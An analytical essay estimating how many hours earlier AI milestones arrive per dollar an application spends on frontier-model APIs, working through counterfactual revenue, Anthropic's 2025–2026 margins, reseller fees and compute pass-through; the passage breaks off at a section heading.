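# How much does spending on frontier AI models speed up AI progress? Estimating the time saved per dollar of API use

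## What the calculation estimates and how its steps fit together

Many software products, such as legal search tools and coding assistants, run on AI models that their makers did not train. These products send requests over the internet to a model owned by a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), and the product's maker pays the developer for this use. Some of the money covers the chips and electricity used to process the requests, and some may help pay for the next, stronger model. The calculation takes the amount the product's maker spends and estimates how much earlier AI reaches a given level of ability because of that spending.

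The worry behind this calculation came up in August 2022, when Ought, a ten-person AI lab, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that searches scientific papers and answers questions about them, and saw it as a contribution to AI safety. One participant asked whether Ought thought that speeding up technology is good in general, or that Elicit "will not speed up AGI capabilities research in a meaningful way". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do. The concern was that software that helps scientists get through the literature also helps the scientists who build AI.

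Ought had met the same objection earlier that year, under a post on its theory of change. It conceded that Elicit makes "a non-zero contribution to ML [machine learning] capabilities", but argued that a tool good enough to speed up AI research a great deal would also speed up research on AI safety, which Ought intended to favour. Even if that argument holds for the tool's users, it doesn't apply to the money paid to the model's developer. An application pays the same price for a request whether its user studies AI safety or designs AI chips, and the developer can spend the proceeds as it likes.

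This spending has since become more of an issue for products like Elicit. Ought spun Elicit off as an independent public benefit corporation with $9 million of venture funding, and by April 2026 it had agreements with about 30% of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies, according to Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026). The same update describes two ways for society to cope with AI. Society could slow the development of stronger models to gain time to prepare, or keep the pace and use early AI systems to prepare faster. A company that takes the second approach has reason to ask how much its own spending on AI models speeds up AI progress.

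Individual subscribers have also asked how much they should donate to offset any harm from paying. *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fear of being "a raindrop in a dangerous flood" and considers matching each month's $20 with a donation to AI safety research. A commenter under *Boycott OpenAI* suggested less than a dollar a month, but admitted to giving no argument for it. Another, in the thread *Jacob Watts's quick takes*, suggested treating a $20 subscription as if the company had found a $20 bill on the ground, and guessed that donating $10 a year would make up for it. Dickens (2025) built a model in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, which gave a mean of 87 cents in donations for each dollar of subscription and a median of 6 cents. For a $240 yearly subscription, the mean is $209 and the median is $14, so both commenters'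 guesses are close to the median. The mean is much higher because the model includes a small chance that the harm is very large.

All these answers are expressed as donations, so they require an estimate of what it would cost to offset the harm that AI companies do. Dickens calls that the hardest number in the model to estimate. An answer in hours doesn't require it, and is also useful to readers who think faster AI progress is good.

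### How an application's money reaches a developer

Developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. API spending here means what an application's maker pays a developer for that access. Developers usually charge by the token. Tokens are the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay this way, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Individuals more often pay a fixed monthly subscription.

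Suppose a developer charges $5 per million tokens that a model reads and $25 per million that it writes (both prices are invented). Summarizing a 20,000-token scientific paper in 1,000 tokens would then cost 10 cents for reading and 2.5 cents for writing, so a million such summaries would cost $125,000.

Anthropic gives the clearest view of what a developer does with the money, because it published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sorts the company's spending into three main costs. The cost of revenue, or serving cost, is the compute (chips, data centres and power) that runs the Claude models for paying customers, work that engineers call inference. Research and development is mostly compute for training new models and for experiments, plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing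 includes the cut that cloud companies and other partners take for reselling access. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers.

The rest of that compute, research compute, matters most for the calculation. It includes everything a developer uses for experiments, training and internal work, but not for serving customers. The final training run, which produces a released model, is a small part of it. Many people confuse the two, and dividing by the cost of a final run when the extra money funds research compute as a whole gives far too large an answer.

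Extra compute should bring stronger models sooner because the strongest models have so far needed more and more of it. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written. They will also need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which growing revenue could justify. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute makes better AI. An application's API bill adds to the revenue in this loop. Better algorithms also drive progress, and finding them takes experiments that need compute too. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, combines both in one quantity.

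### The chain

The whole calculation fits on two lines:

> Extra research compute = API spending × counterfactual share × kept share × pass-through × new share × research share

> Time saved = extra research compute ÷ total research compute ÷ growth rate

The counterfactual share is the part of the spending that frontier developers would not have received without the application. If Elicit closed, some of its customers would switch to a chatbot built on the same models, so their money would still reach the developers.

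The kept share is the part of each revenue dollar left after serving costs, partner fees and other costs that rise with sales.

Pass-through is the extra compute spending that results when a company keeps one extra dollar. It can be below one because a rich company's spending may not be limited by lack of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand. Pass-through can also exceed one because higher revenue helps a company raise more from investors. Dickens assumes that a dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a company's valuation and that companies raise 5% to 20% of their valuation in new capital, which gives $0.35 to $1.40 of new capital per dollar of revenue.

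The new share is the part of the purchased compute that adds to frontier developers' combined compute. It includes chips that would otherwise have gone to other kinds of users, but not chips that one frontier developer outbids another for. There are plenty of such chips to buy from outside the group, since the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

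The research share is the fraction of that new compute used for research rather than for serving customers. The kept share already removes the cost of serving this application, and the research share then removes the chips that the developer buys with the remaining money but uses to serve other customers.

The growth rate, g, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute grows in a year. Fourfold growth gives a g of about 1.39. If the calculation uses effective compute, g has to be the growth rate of effective compute, which is higher and so reduces the time saved.

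The following example works through the chain of steps with invented round numbers. At the prices above, an application would have to summarise 800 million papers a year to reach this bill.

| Step | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| API spending in one year | $100 million | $100 million |
| × counterfactual share | 0.5 | $50 million |
| × kept share | 0.6 | $30 million |
| × pass-through | 0.8 | $24 million |
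| × new share | 0.5 | $12 million |
| × research share | 0.5 | $6 million |
| ÷ all frontier research compute that year | $30 billion | 0.0002 |
| ÷ growth rate | 1.39 per year | 0.000144 years |
| × hours in a year | 8,760 | 1.26 hours |

The first six rows are in dollars, so dividing $6 million by $30 billion gives a fraction with no unit, 0.02%. The growth rate is per year, so dividing the fraction by it gives a time in years. Together, these last two divisions convert extra compute into time. Compute that grows fourfold in a year grows by 0.02% in about an hour and a quarter, so developers who have 0.02% more compute than they would have had are about an hour and a quarter ahead. Measuring compute in dollars avoids having to count chips, so long as the extra chips cost about as much as the rest.

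The calculation multiplies its steps together, so their errors multiply too. If each of the five factors between the bill and the $6 million were half as large, the estimate would fall to 1/32 of its value, a little over two minutes.

### Marginal and average effects

The hour and a quarter is a marginal effect, the difference that one small addition makes when everything else stays in place. Here it is the difference between the application paying its bill and not paying it, with the other customers, the investors and the rival developers still there in either case.

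The shortcut of dividing total progress by total revenue gives more than six times the result in the table. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 at an annual rate of about $105 billion. If that revenue bought a year of AI progress, each $100 million bought 8.3 hours.

The shortcut gives an average and considerably overstates the effect of revenue. Part of the $105 billion was spent on serving the customers who paid it. Investors funded much of the research and would have kept funding some of it if sales had been lower. Some customers of any one application would have bought the same models another way without it.

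The time saved depends on the proportion by which a developer's research compute rises. At fourfold yearly growth, doubling that compute puts the developer half a year ahead, whether the doubling costs $1 billion or $30 billion, so each further dollar saves less time than the one before. The two-line formula ignores this decline, which makes little difference when the addition is 0.02%, but for a full doubling it would give 0.72 of a year instead of the correct 0.5. The marginal figure for one application therefore can't be scaled up to a developer's entire revenue to estimate what would happen if all the customers left.

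### Three choices to fix first

People who agree about every factor can still get different answers because they have asked different questions. Three things need settling before any arithmetic.

The time saved also depends on whether the spending lasts, since the table covers a single year. If the application pays $100 million again the next year while frontier research spending triples, its share shrinks to a third and the time saved falls to about 25 minutes. If the bill grows as fast as the frontier does, the share stays at 0.02% and developers stay about an hour and a quarter ahead. They do not gain another hour and a quarter every year, so adding up the years would overstate the effect of a steady customer.

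The estimate also depends on whether it covers one developer or the whole frontier. Suppose the developer that receives the money accounts for $10 billion of the $30 billion. Measured against its own research compute, the same $6 million puts it 3.8 hours ahead. The new share rises as well, since chips outbid from a rival are new to the buyer. This figure is the right one for someone who cares which company leads, but it is a poor guide to when anyone first reaches a given ability, because the company that gains the hours may be in second place. The leader does change. You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together partly because Anthropic grew so fast from behind that it overtook OpenAI, so its growth alone would be misleading. The estimates here are for the whole frontier unless a developer is named.

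The last is the capability level whose date the spending is supposed to move. "AI progress" has no date, so time saved has to mean how much earlier a particular milestone arrives with the spending than without it. Elicit's update offers a usable example, AI R&D parity, which is the point at which frontier developers would rather dismiss all their human researchers than all their AIs. The update gives a median forecast of about 2030 and cites forecasters who put the date at early 2030 and early 2031. Money spent in 2026 might bring the next model forward by an hour and parity by more or less than that, so an estimate is ambiguous unless it names its milestone.

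## From the application's bill to what the developer keeps

### Setting the spending figure

The calculation starts from what an application's maker pays for frontier models in a year, not from the application's sales. A legal search tool might take in $50 million from law firms and spend $10 million of it on models, with the rest going to salaries, hosting and profit. Starting from the $50 million would make the estimate five times too high. No fixed ratio converts sales into model spending, because a young company can spend more on models than it earns from sales while its investors cover the gap.

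The figure should also exclude payments for other kinds of models. The coding tool Cursor offers a model called Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. Moonshot publishes its models for others to customise and run, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may earn nothing from a request to Composer.

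An outsider can estimate an application's bill from token counts and list prices. Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its Sonnet 5.5 model, $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. At those prices, summarizing a 20,000-token paper in 1,000 tokens costs 5 cents with Sonnet, 10 cents with Opus and 25 cents with Fable. A $10 million bill would pay for 200 million summaries with Sonnet but 40 million with Fable, so guessing the wrong model can make the estimate wrong by a factor of five.

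Many customers also pay less than list price. Anthropic charges less when a customer sends the same input repeatedly (prompt caching) and when the work can wait (batch processing). A coding tool that sends the same files with every request can save a good deal through caching. Large buyers may negotiate further discounts, and a developer may give start-ups free credits, which bring it no money. The estimate should use the cash customers pay after discounts and credits.

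Many customers buy Claude from a cloud company instead of from Anthropic. Amazon and Google handled $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The spending figure should include everything the application's maker paid for the model through such a reseller, but not the storage and ordinary servers on the same invoice. The reseller's fee comes off later, in the kept share, so subtracting it here too would count it twice.

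The bill also needs a date, because customers' spending on AI models is growing so fast that "the annual bill" can mean several things. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that this means a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900, even counting those who cut back or left.

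A bill that grows ninefold in a year at a steady pace grows about 20% a month. If the latest month came to $1 million, the past twelve months add up to $5.3 million. The run rate, which is the latest month multiplied by twelve, is $12 million, more than twice that total.

For a single year, it is simplest to compare twelve months of actual payments with the frontier's research compute over the same months. Payments that continue for several years need a separate calculation for each year, because the bill, the share the developer keeps and the total research compute all change. Past growth is a poor guide to later years. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue growth at 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so a customer can do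 the same work next year for a smaller bill.

### How large real bills are

Anthropic updated the prospectus for its share sale on 2 November with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* both report from the filing that more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the twelve months to 30 September 2026, more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. A year earlier, about 950 customers had reached $100,000.

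Each threshold includes the customers above it. Subtracting one from the next gives the number in each band:

| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Approximate number of customers |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 250 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 |
| Less than $100,000 | 40 million |

The last row comes from Sacra, which also reports that the 11,900 largest customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million paid about $230 each, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month. An application with a $10 million bill would therefore be one of Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers, but would supply only 0.03% of its revenue.

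The very largest bills are far bigger. Five customers accounted for roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Revenue over those months was $33.24 billion, so the five paid about $8.3 billion in total, an average of $1.7 billion each. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, which works out to a little over half a billion dollars each.

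Anthropic did not name the five customers. These figures are upper limits on API bills because the thresholds count everything a customer pays, including subscriptions for its own staff. More than half of the customers above $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, according to Financial Express. A bank whose employees write reports with Claude can be in the same band as a company that sells a product built on Claude.

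### Lower and upper bounds on the counterfactual share

Nobody can observe what customers would have done without the application, so the counterfactual share is better estimated as a range than as a single number.

Suppose a research tool spends $10 million on frontier models. Without the tool, customers responsible for $8 million of that would use a chatbot or a rival tool that also runs on frontier models, and the rest would go back to reading papers themselves. If the customers who switch would cause as much model spending as before, frontier developers would lose only $2 million in revenue, so the counterfactual share is 0.2.

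But the people who switch may use the models much less. A tool that reads 500 papers to answer one question uses far more tokens than a researcher who asks a chatbot the same question. If the switchers' usage brought in only a quarter as much revenue as before, frontier developers would still receive $2 million of the $8 million. They would lose $8 million of the original $10 million, and the counterfactual share would rise to 0.8.

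The time saved is proportional to the counterfactual share. In the earlier example, a $100 million bill and a share of 0.5 gave 1.26 hours. A share of 0.2 gives 30 minutes, and a share of 0.8 gives two hours. The application's maker can narrow the range by asking customers who cancel what they use instead and how heavily they use it. Asking only whether they would switch isn't enough, because the share could be 0.2 or 0.8 depending on how heavily they use the replacement.

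One could argue for a figure below 0.2. Anthropic states in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic is turning away work for lack of chips, it can sell the capacity that one application gives up to another customer, and its revenue barely changes. The argument is weaker if Anthropic responds to extra demand by renting more chips, which it also does. In that case the application brings in extra revenue, but Anthropic pays more to serve it. The shortage therefore lowers either the counterfactual share or the kept share, and lowering both because of it would underestimate the effect.

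The share can also exceed 1, because an application may introduce AI to people who then buy their own subscriptions, or it may reveal a market that the developer enters later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the prospectus, compares Anthropic with Microsoft, which built Excel after Lotus 1-2-3 had shown there was demand for spreadsheets. Anthropic has since entered the market for legal software with Claude for Legal. If an earlier legal application helped create that market, some of Anthropic's revenue there is also an effect of the application, though it isn't on the application's bill. Few makers will have the evidence to estimate this effect, so 1 is a sensible ceiling for the rest.

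An estimate for a single developer needs a different counterfactual share, because customers can move their spending to a rival. Sacra cites a Forbes report that the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Anthropic lost that money, but it stayed within the frontier. In the research-tool example, if all $8 million of the switchers' spending continues and half of it goes to a rival developer, the counterfactual share is still 0.2 for the whole frontier but 0.6 for the developer that supplied the tool.

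### What Anthropic keeps of each dollar

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. That left $13.91 billion, or 85 cents of each dollar. In the first half of 2025, revenue was $1.16 billion and serving cost $1.02 billion, which left 12 cents of each dollar.

Sales, marketing and partnerships, which include the resellers' fees, cost $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026 and $120 million a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable. Subtracting these costs leaves 66 cents for 2026 and 2 cents for 2025.

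Anthropic also pays for the compute behind free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026 and $119 million a year earlier. Subtracting this as well leaves Anthropic with about 62 cents per dollar in 2026 and a loss of 8 or 9 cents per dollar in 2025. Parekh notes that some analysts put a fuller gross margin in the low 60s, consistent with the 2026 figure.

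Free access also seems to explain why Tom's Hardware reports that sales and marketing grew 16-fold over the year, while Asianet Newsable reports 26-fold. Without the compute used for free access, spending rose from $120 million to $3.17 billion, or 26-fold. Adding that compute to both years' figures gives 16-fold growth.

The margin improved because revenue grew 14-fold while serving costs grew only 2.3-fold. Anthropic had bought most of its capacity long before demand surged, and the surge filled that capacity with paying work. More efficient models also helped. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it made the change "while preserving our margins". A developer can therefore cut its price without reducing the share of revenue it keeps.

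An estimate for a bill from 2024 or early 2025 can't use the 2026 margin, because margins have changed so much since then. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (November 2025) put Anthropic's gross margin for 2024 at minus 94%, so the company spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. The same report gave projections of 50% for 2025 and 77% for 2028. Anthropic passed the 2028 projection in the first half of 2026, if the projection and the prospectus define the margin in the same way.

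When the kept share is negative, the two-line formula gives a delay to AI progress instead of time saved. That is correct for the direct flow of cash, since each sale used up money that the developer could have spent on research. But companies accepted these losses because growing sales helped them raise money from investors, which the formula leaves out. An estimate for those years has to add the investors' response separately, because multiplying a loss by a pass-through above 1 only makes the loss bigger.

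### What OpenAI's accounts add

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute and owns part of the company, made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs.

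OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $2.76 that year, based on Free Press Journal's report of $12.65 billion in operating expenses and nearly $4.6 billion in revenue. But total cost is a poor guide to the share of revenue a developer keeps after serving customers, because it also includes research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.04 per dollar of revenue but kept 85 cents after serving costs, since most of the spending was on research.

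We can't work out OpenAI's serving cost from the payments to Microsoft either. Half of $34 billion is $17 billion. Even if all $17 billion had been cost of revenue and made up 81% of it, total cost of revenue would have been about $21 billion, more than OpenAI's whole revenue. The true serving cost could be anywhere below $21 billion.

A company-wide margin for OpenAI would be a poor guide to the margin on its API. DonanımHaber reported a projection of $1.8 billion in API revenue for 2025, about 14% of OpenAI's revenue that year. Most of the rest would come from ChatGPT, where subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for very different amounts of use and many users pay nothing.

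Anthropic's kept share is the best available substitute for OpenAI's. According to Sacra, OpenAI has been cutting API prices aggressively to compete for developers, so it may keep less per dollar than Anthropic does. A wider range, from 0.4 to 0.85, would allow for that, though the lower end is a guess.

### Why an extra dollar differs from the average dollar

The 85 and 66 cents are averages over all of Anthropic's customers, but the calculation needs the amount Anthropic keeps from one more API customer. Several of the costs behind the averages differ for that customer.

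Anthropic doesn't buy more advertising when one application's bill rises by $1 million, so most of the marketing budget shouldn't be subtracted from that million. The cost of free users doesn't rise either, unless the application sends people to the free version of Claude. Of the costs that reduce the kept share from 85 cents to 66, partner fees are the main one that rises directly with a customer's spending, and only if the customer buys through a reseller.

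Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in such fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through resellers. If the rate was the same in 2026, Anthropic kept about 69 cents of each dollar of reseller sales and 85 cents of each dollar of direct sales. The average after partner fees and marketing, 66 cents, is therefore too low for direct sales. It is roughly right for reseller sales, but only because the reseller's fee is close to the average cost of partner fees and marketing combined.

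Anthropic's API customers and subscribers also cost different amounts to serve, but its overall serving cost limits the difference, even without separate margins for the two groups. Customers who pay by use supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and serving all customers cost 14.6 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half. Even if subscribers had cost nothing to serve, usage-based customers would have cost 18.5 cents per dollar of their revenue (14.6 / 0.79). Anthropic therefore kept at least 81 cents of the average usage-based dollar before partner fees, assuming that the 79% share also held for the first half alone.

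The margin on an individual customer can still be well below that average. Suppose a large buyer negotiates half off the list price and pays $10 million for $20 million of work at list price. If the other customers pay list price, the work costs Anthropic about $2.9 million to serve, so it keeps 71 cents of each dollar instead of 85. Discounts for batch work and caching should reduce the margin less, because they save the developer compute or let it run the work at quieter times.

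The cost of extra chips may matter more. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute in the third quarter of 2026 through short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. The company expects to use more of this compute in the near term. An additional customer's requests cost more to serve than the average request if they run on chips at short-term prices.

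The compute cost of growth can change a lot between quarters. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's total compute spending rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. From the second to the third, it rose by about 80 cents per extra dollar, as revenue grew by $5.4 billion and compute spending by about $4.3 billion. This spending includes research and training, so these ratios don't measure serving costs alone, and Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute spending does not establish a gross margin. The increase still suggests that the first-half estimate, in which Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar, could be too high for a customer who arrived in the autumn. If short-term chips cost twice as much as the average (an invented figure), serving would take 29 cents of each dollar and Anthropic would keep 71.

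An extra customer may add almost nothing to Anthropic's spending, because Anthropic signs for most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. It states in its prospectus that this compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". If Anthropic pays for the chips whether or not the application exists, it keeps nearly all of the extra dollar as cash. But the chips that process the application's requests can't run experiments at the same time, so research loses compute. Charging the average serving cost roughly accounts for that loss. An estimate that sets the kept share at 1 has to subtract those chips from research compute later on.

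### Gross and net booking

Companies can record a sale made through a reseller in two ways. Suppose an application's maker pays Amazon $10 million for Claude, and Amazon keeps $1.6 million as its fee. Under gross booking, Anthropic records $10 million of revenue and lists the fee as a cost. Under net booking, it records $8.4 million of revenue and doesn't list the fee.

Anthropic uses gross booking, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in the sale, the party that supplies the product to the customer, and the cloud company as its sales channel. The choice of method affects the 48% of its revenue that, according to Parekh, resellers handled in the first half of 2026. Parekh adds that reports conflict on which method OpenAI uses for its sales through cloud partners.

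If serving costs $1.5 million, Anthropic keeps $6.9 million of the $10 million under either accounting method. But the reported margin after serving costs is 85% under the gross method and about 82% under the net method, because the net method divides the $6.9 million by a smaller revenue figure. Multiplying the customer's $10 million by the net margin gives $8.2 million, which is $1.3 million too much because it doesn't account for the fee. Using the gross margin also gives too high a figure unless you subtract the fee separately.

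An estimate can avoid the problem by starting with what the customer paid, subtracting the reseller's fee and the serving cost in dollars, and only then dividing what is left by the customer's payment to get the share the developer keeps.

When a customer buys Claude from Google Cloud, the reseller's fee goes to Google, which also trains frontier models. An estimate for Anthropic alone should leave that fee out, but an estimate for the whole frontier should add back whatever Google has left of it after selling costs. That amount is not public, so the kept share for the whole frontier is somewhere between 0.69 and 0.85 when Google is the reseller.

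### A $10 million bill in both years

The table applies the averages from the two half-years to the same $10 million bill. It uses the 2025 reseller fee of 16 cents per dollar in both columns.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the application's maker | $10 million | $10 million |
| Serving cost | $8.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Kept, direct purchase | $1.2 million | $8.5 million |
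| Kept, purchase through a reseller | –$0.4 million | $6.9 million |
| Kept, after average partner fees and marketing | $0.2 million | $6.6 million |

In 2025 Anthropic gained from the average customer who bought directly but lost slightly on the average one who came through a reseller. In 2026 it gained from both, and the gains differed by about a fifth.

For a current bill paid directly to Anthropic, 0.85 is a reasonable upper figure for the share the developer keeps. The share falls to about 0.69 if the purchase goes through a reseller, and to roughly the same figure if the purchase is direct but runs on chips at twice the average cost. With both a reseller and the costlier chips, it is about 0.55. A central value of 0.7 with a range of 0.55 to 0.85 covers these cases.

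When margins rise, the amount a developer keeps grows faster than an application's bill. If an application's maker paid Anthropic $1.1 million directly at 2025 margins and later $10 million directly at 2026 margins, Anthropic would keep about $130,000 of the first payment and $8.5 million of the second, or about 64 times as much. Applying the 2026 margin to both payments would overstate the amount kept from the first by a factor of about seven.

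The amount the developer keeps is then multiplied by the counterfactual share. With the research tool's bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, between $1.7 million and $6.8 million of the $8.5 million from the direct purchase in 2026 is money that frontier developers would not otherwise have had.

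## Whether the developer buys more compute with the money, and when

A $10 million bill gives the developer $1.7 million to $6.8 million of new money, which speeds up AI only if the developer spends it on chips it would not have bought anyway. At a pass-through of 0.8, each dollar of new money leads to 80 cents of extra compute. If the pass-through is zero, the developer saves the money and the payment has no effect on AI progress.

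One more dollar from a customer is unlikely to decide whether Anthropic can afford another chip. According to Parekh, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments. A pass-through of one, meaning that each extra dollar of revenue adds a dollar of compute spending, is a natural first guess because the industry spends so heavily on chips, but it would be right for a company that spends whatever it receives.

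### Short of money, short of compute, or holding back

A developer that is short of money can find chips to rent but can't pay for them. Extra revenue lets it rent more, so pass-through is close to one, minus the share spent on salaries and offices.

When a developer can't get more chips because suppliers have sold their existing capacity and new data centres take time to build, an extra dollar of API revenue buys almost no compute at first. How much it buys later depends on whether it makes the developer's next compute contract larger. Meanwhile, serving the customer uses chips that the developer might have used for research.

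A developer can also have enough money and chips and still hold back on training, for example because it doesn't trust its safety measures. An extra dollar has no effect on the training schedule until the developer stops holding back, though it will then have more to spend.

### Where Anthropic stood in late 2026

Anthropic had plenty of cash. At the end of June, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's review of the prospectus. By the end of September Anthropic held about $132 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In November it sold shares to the public and to business partners, and expected to raise $104.8 billion after fees, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic expects 104.8 billion net of two operations*. The two sums total about $237 billion.

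The compute contracts are far larger than the cash. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in Anthropic's first public prospectus and got roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's own total was $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That figure leaves out agreements with no fixed dollar amount, worth another $150 billion to $175 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The Tom's Hardware sum includes most of those agreements, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

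Anthropic doesn't need all of this money now. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. Anthropic pays for most capacity as it arrives, so it can sign a contract in 2026 for chips it will pay for from its 2028 revenue.

Anthropic can also get others to buy the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy TPUs (AI chips that Google designs) and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan. Broadcom, which gains from the sale of the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion of loans, guaranteed by Google, pays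 for five data centres.

Anthropic announced this programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion, more than five times that revenue, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That conclusion depends partly on the guarantees, which came from suppliers that have an interest in selling more chips and can stop offering them.

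Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply, which suggests a shortage of compute. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, it told investors that future use of advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it is asking investors to accept hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts. Its purchase of costly short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, is better evidence.

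However, Anthropic cut its prices in September. More efficient models made part of the cut possible, but a company that has to turn customers away would not usually lower its prices. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames this mostly on the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. If either is right, the shortage may ease sooner than Anthropic suggests.

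There is less evidence that Anthropic is holding back by choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI to improve more slowly. After the share sale he promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to outside evaluators, but not to a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in. Anthropic has not slowed its purchases either. Between the end of June and late October it signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. But it could stock up on chips and still train more slowly with them, so its purchases don't show whether it is holding back.

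Anthropic therefore looks short of compute, but it could still run short of money later in the decade. The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall before December 2030. If revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year until then, it will bring in about $283 billion over 50 months, for a total of $520 billion including the cash. That leaves about $70 billion after the commitments for four years of staff, marketing, partner fees and any further compute. Partner fees and marketing alone cost over $3 billion in the first half of 2026. So if growth stalls, Anthropic will probably need all its money by about 2030, and money it kept in 2026 will pay for chips. If growth continues, the money kept in 2026 will make little difference.

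Google has more cash than Anthropic, and one application's bill can hardly affect what it can afford. OpenAI is probably closer to being short of money. In October 2026 it was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI also told investors that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased their use and that more cuts were possible. A company with no spare chips would have little reason to invite more use. A dollar paid to OpenAI may therefore have a higher pass-through, and may take less compute from research, than a dollar paid to Anthropic.

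### When a kept dollar can become chips

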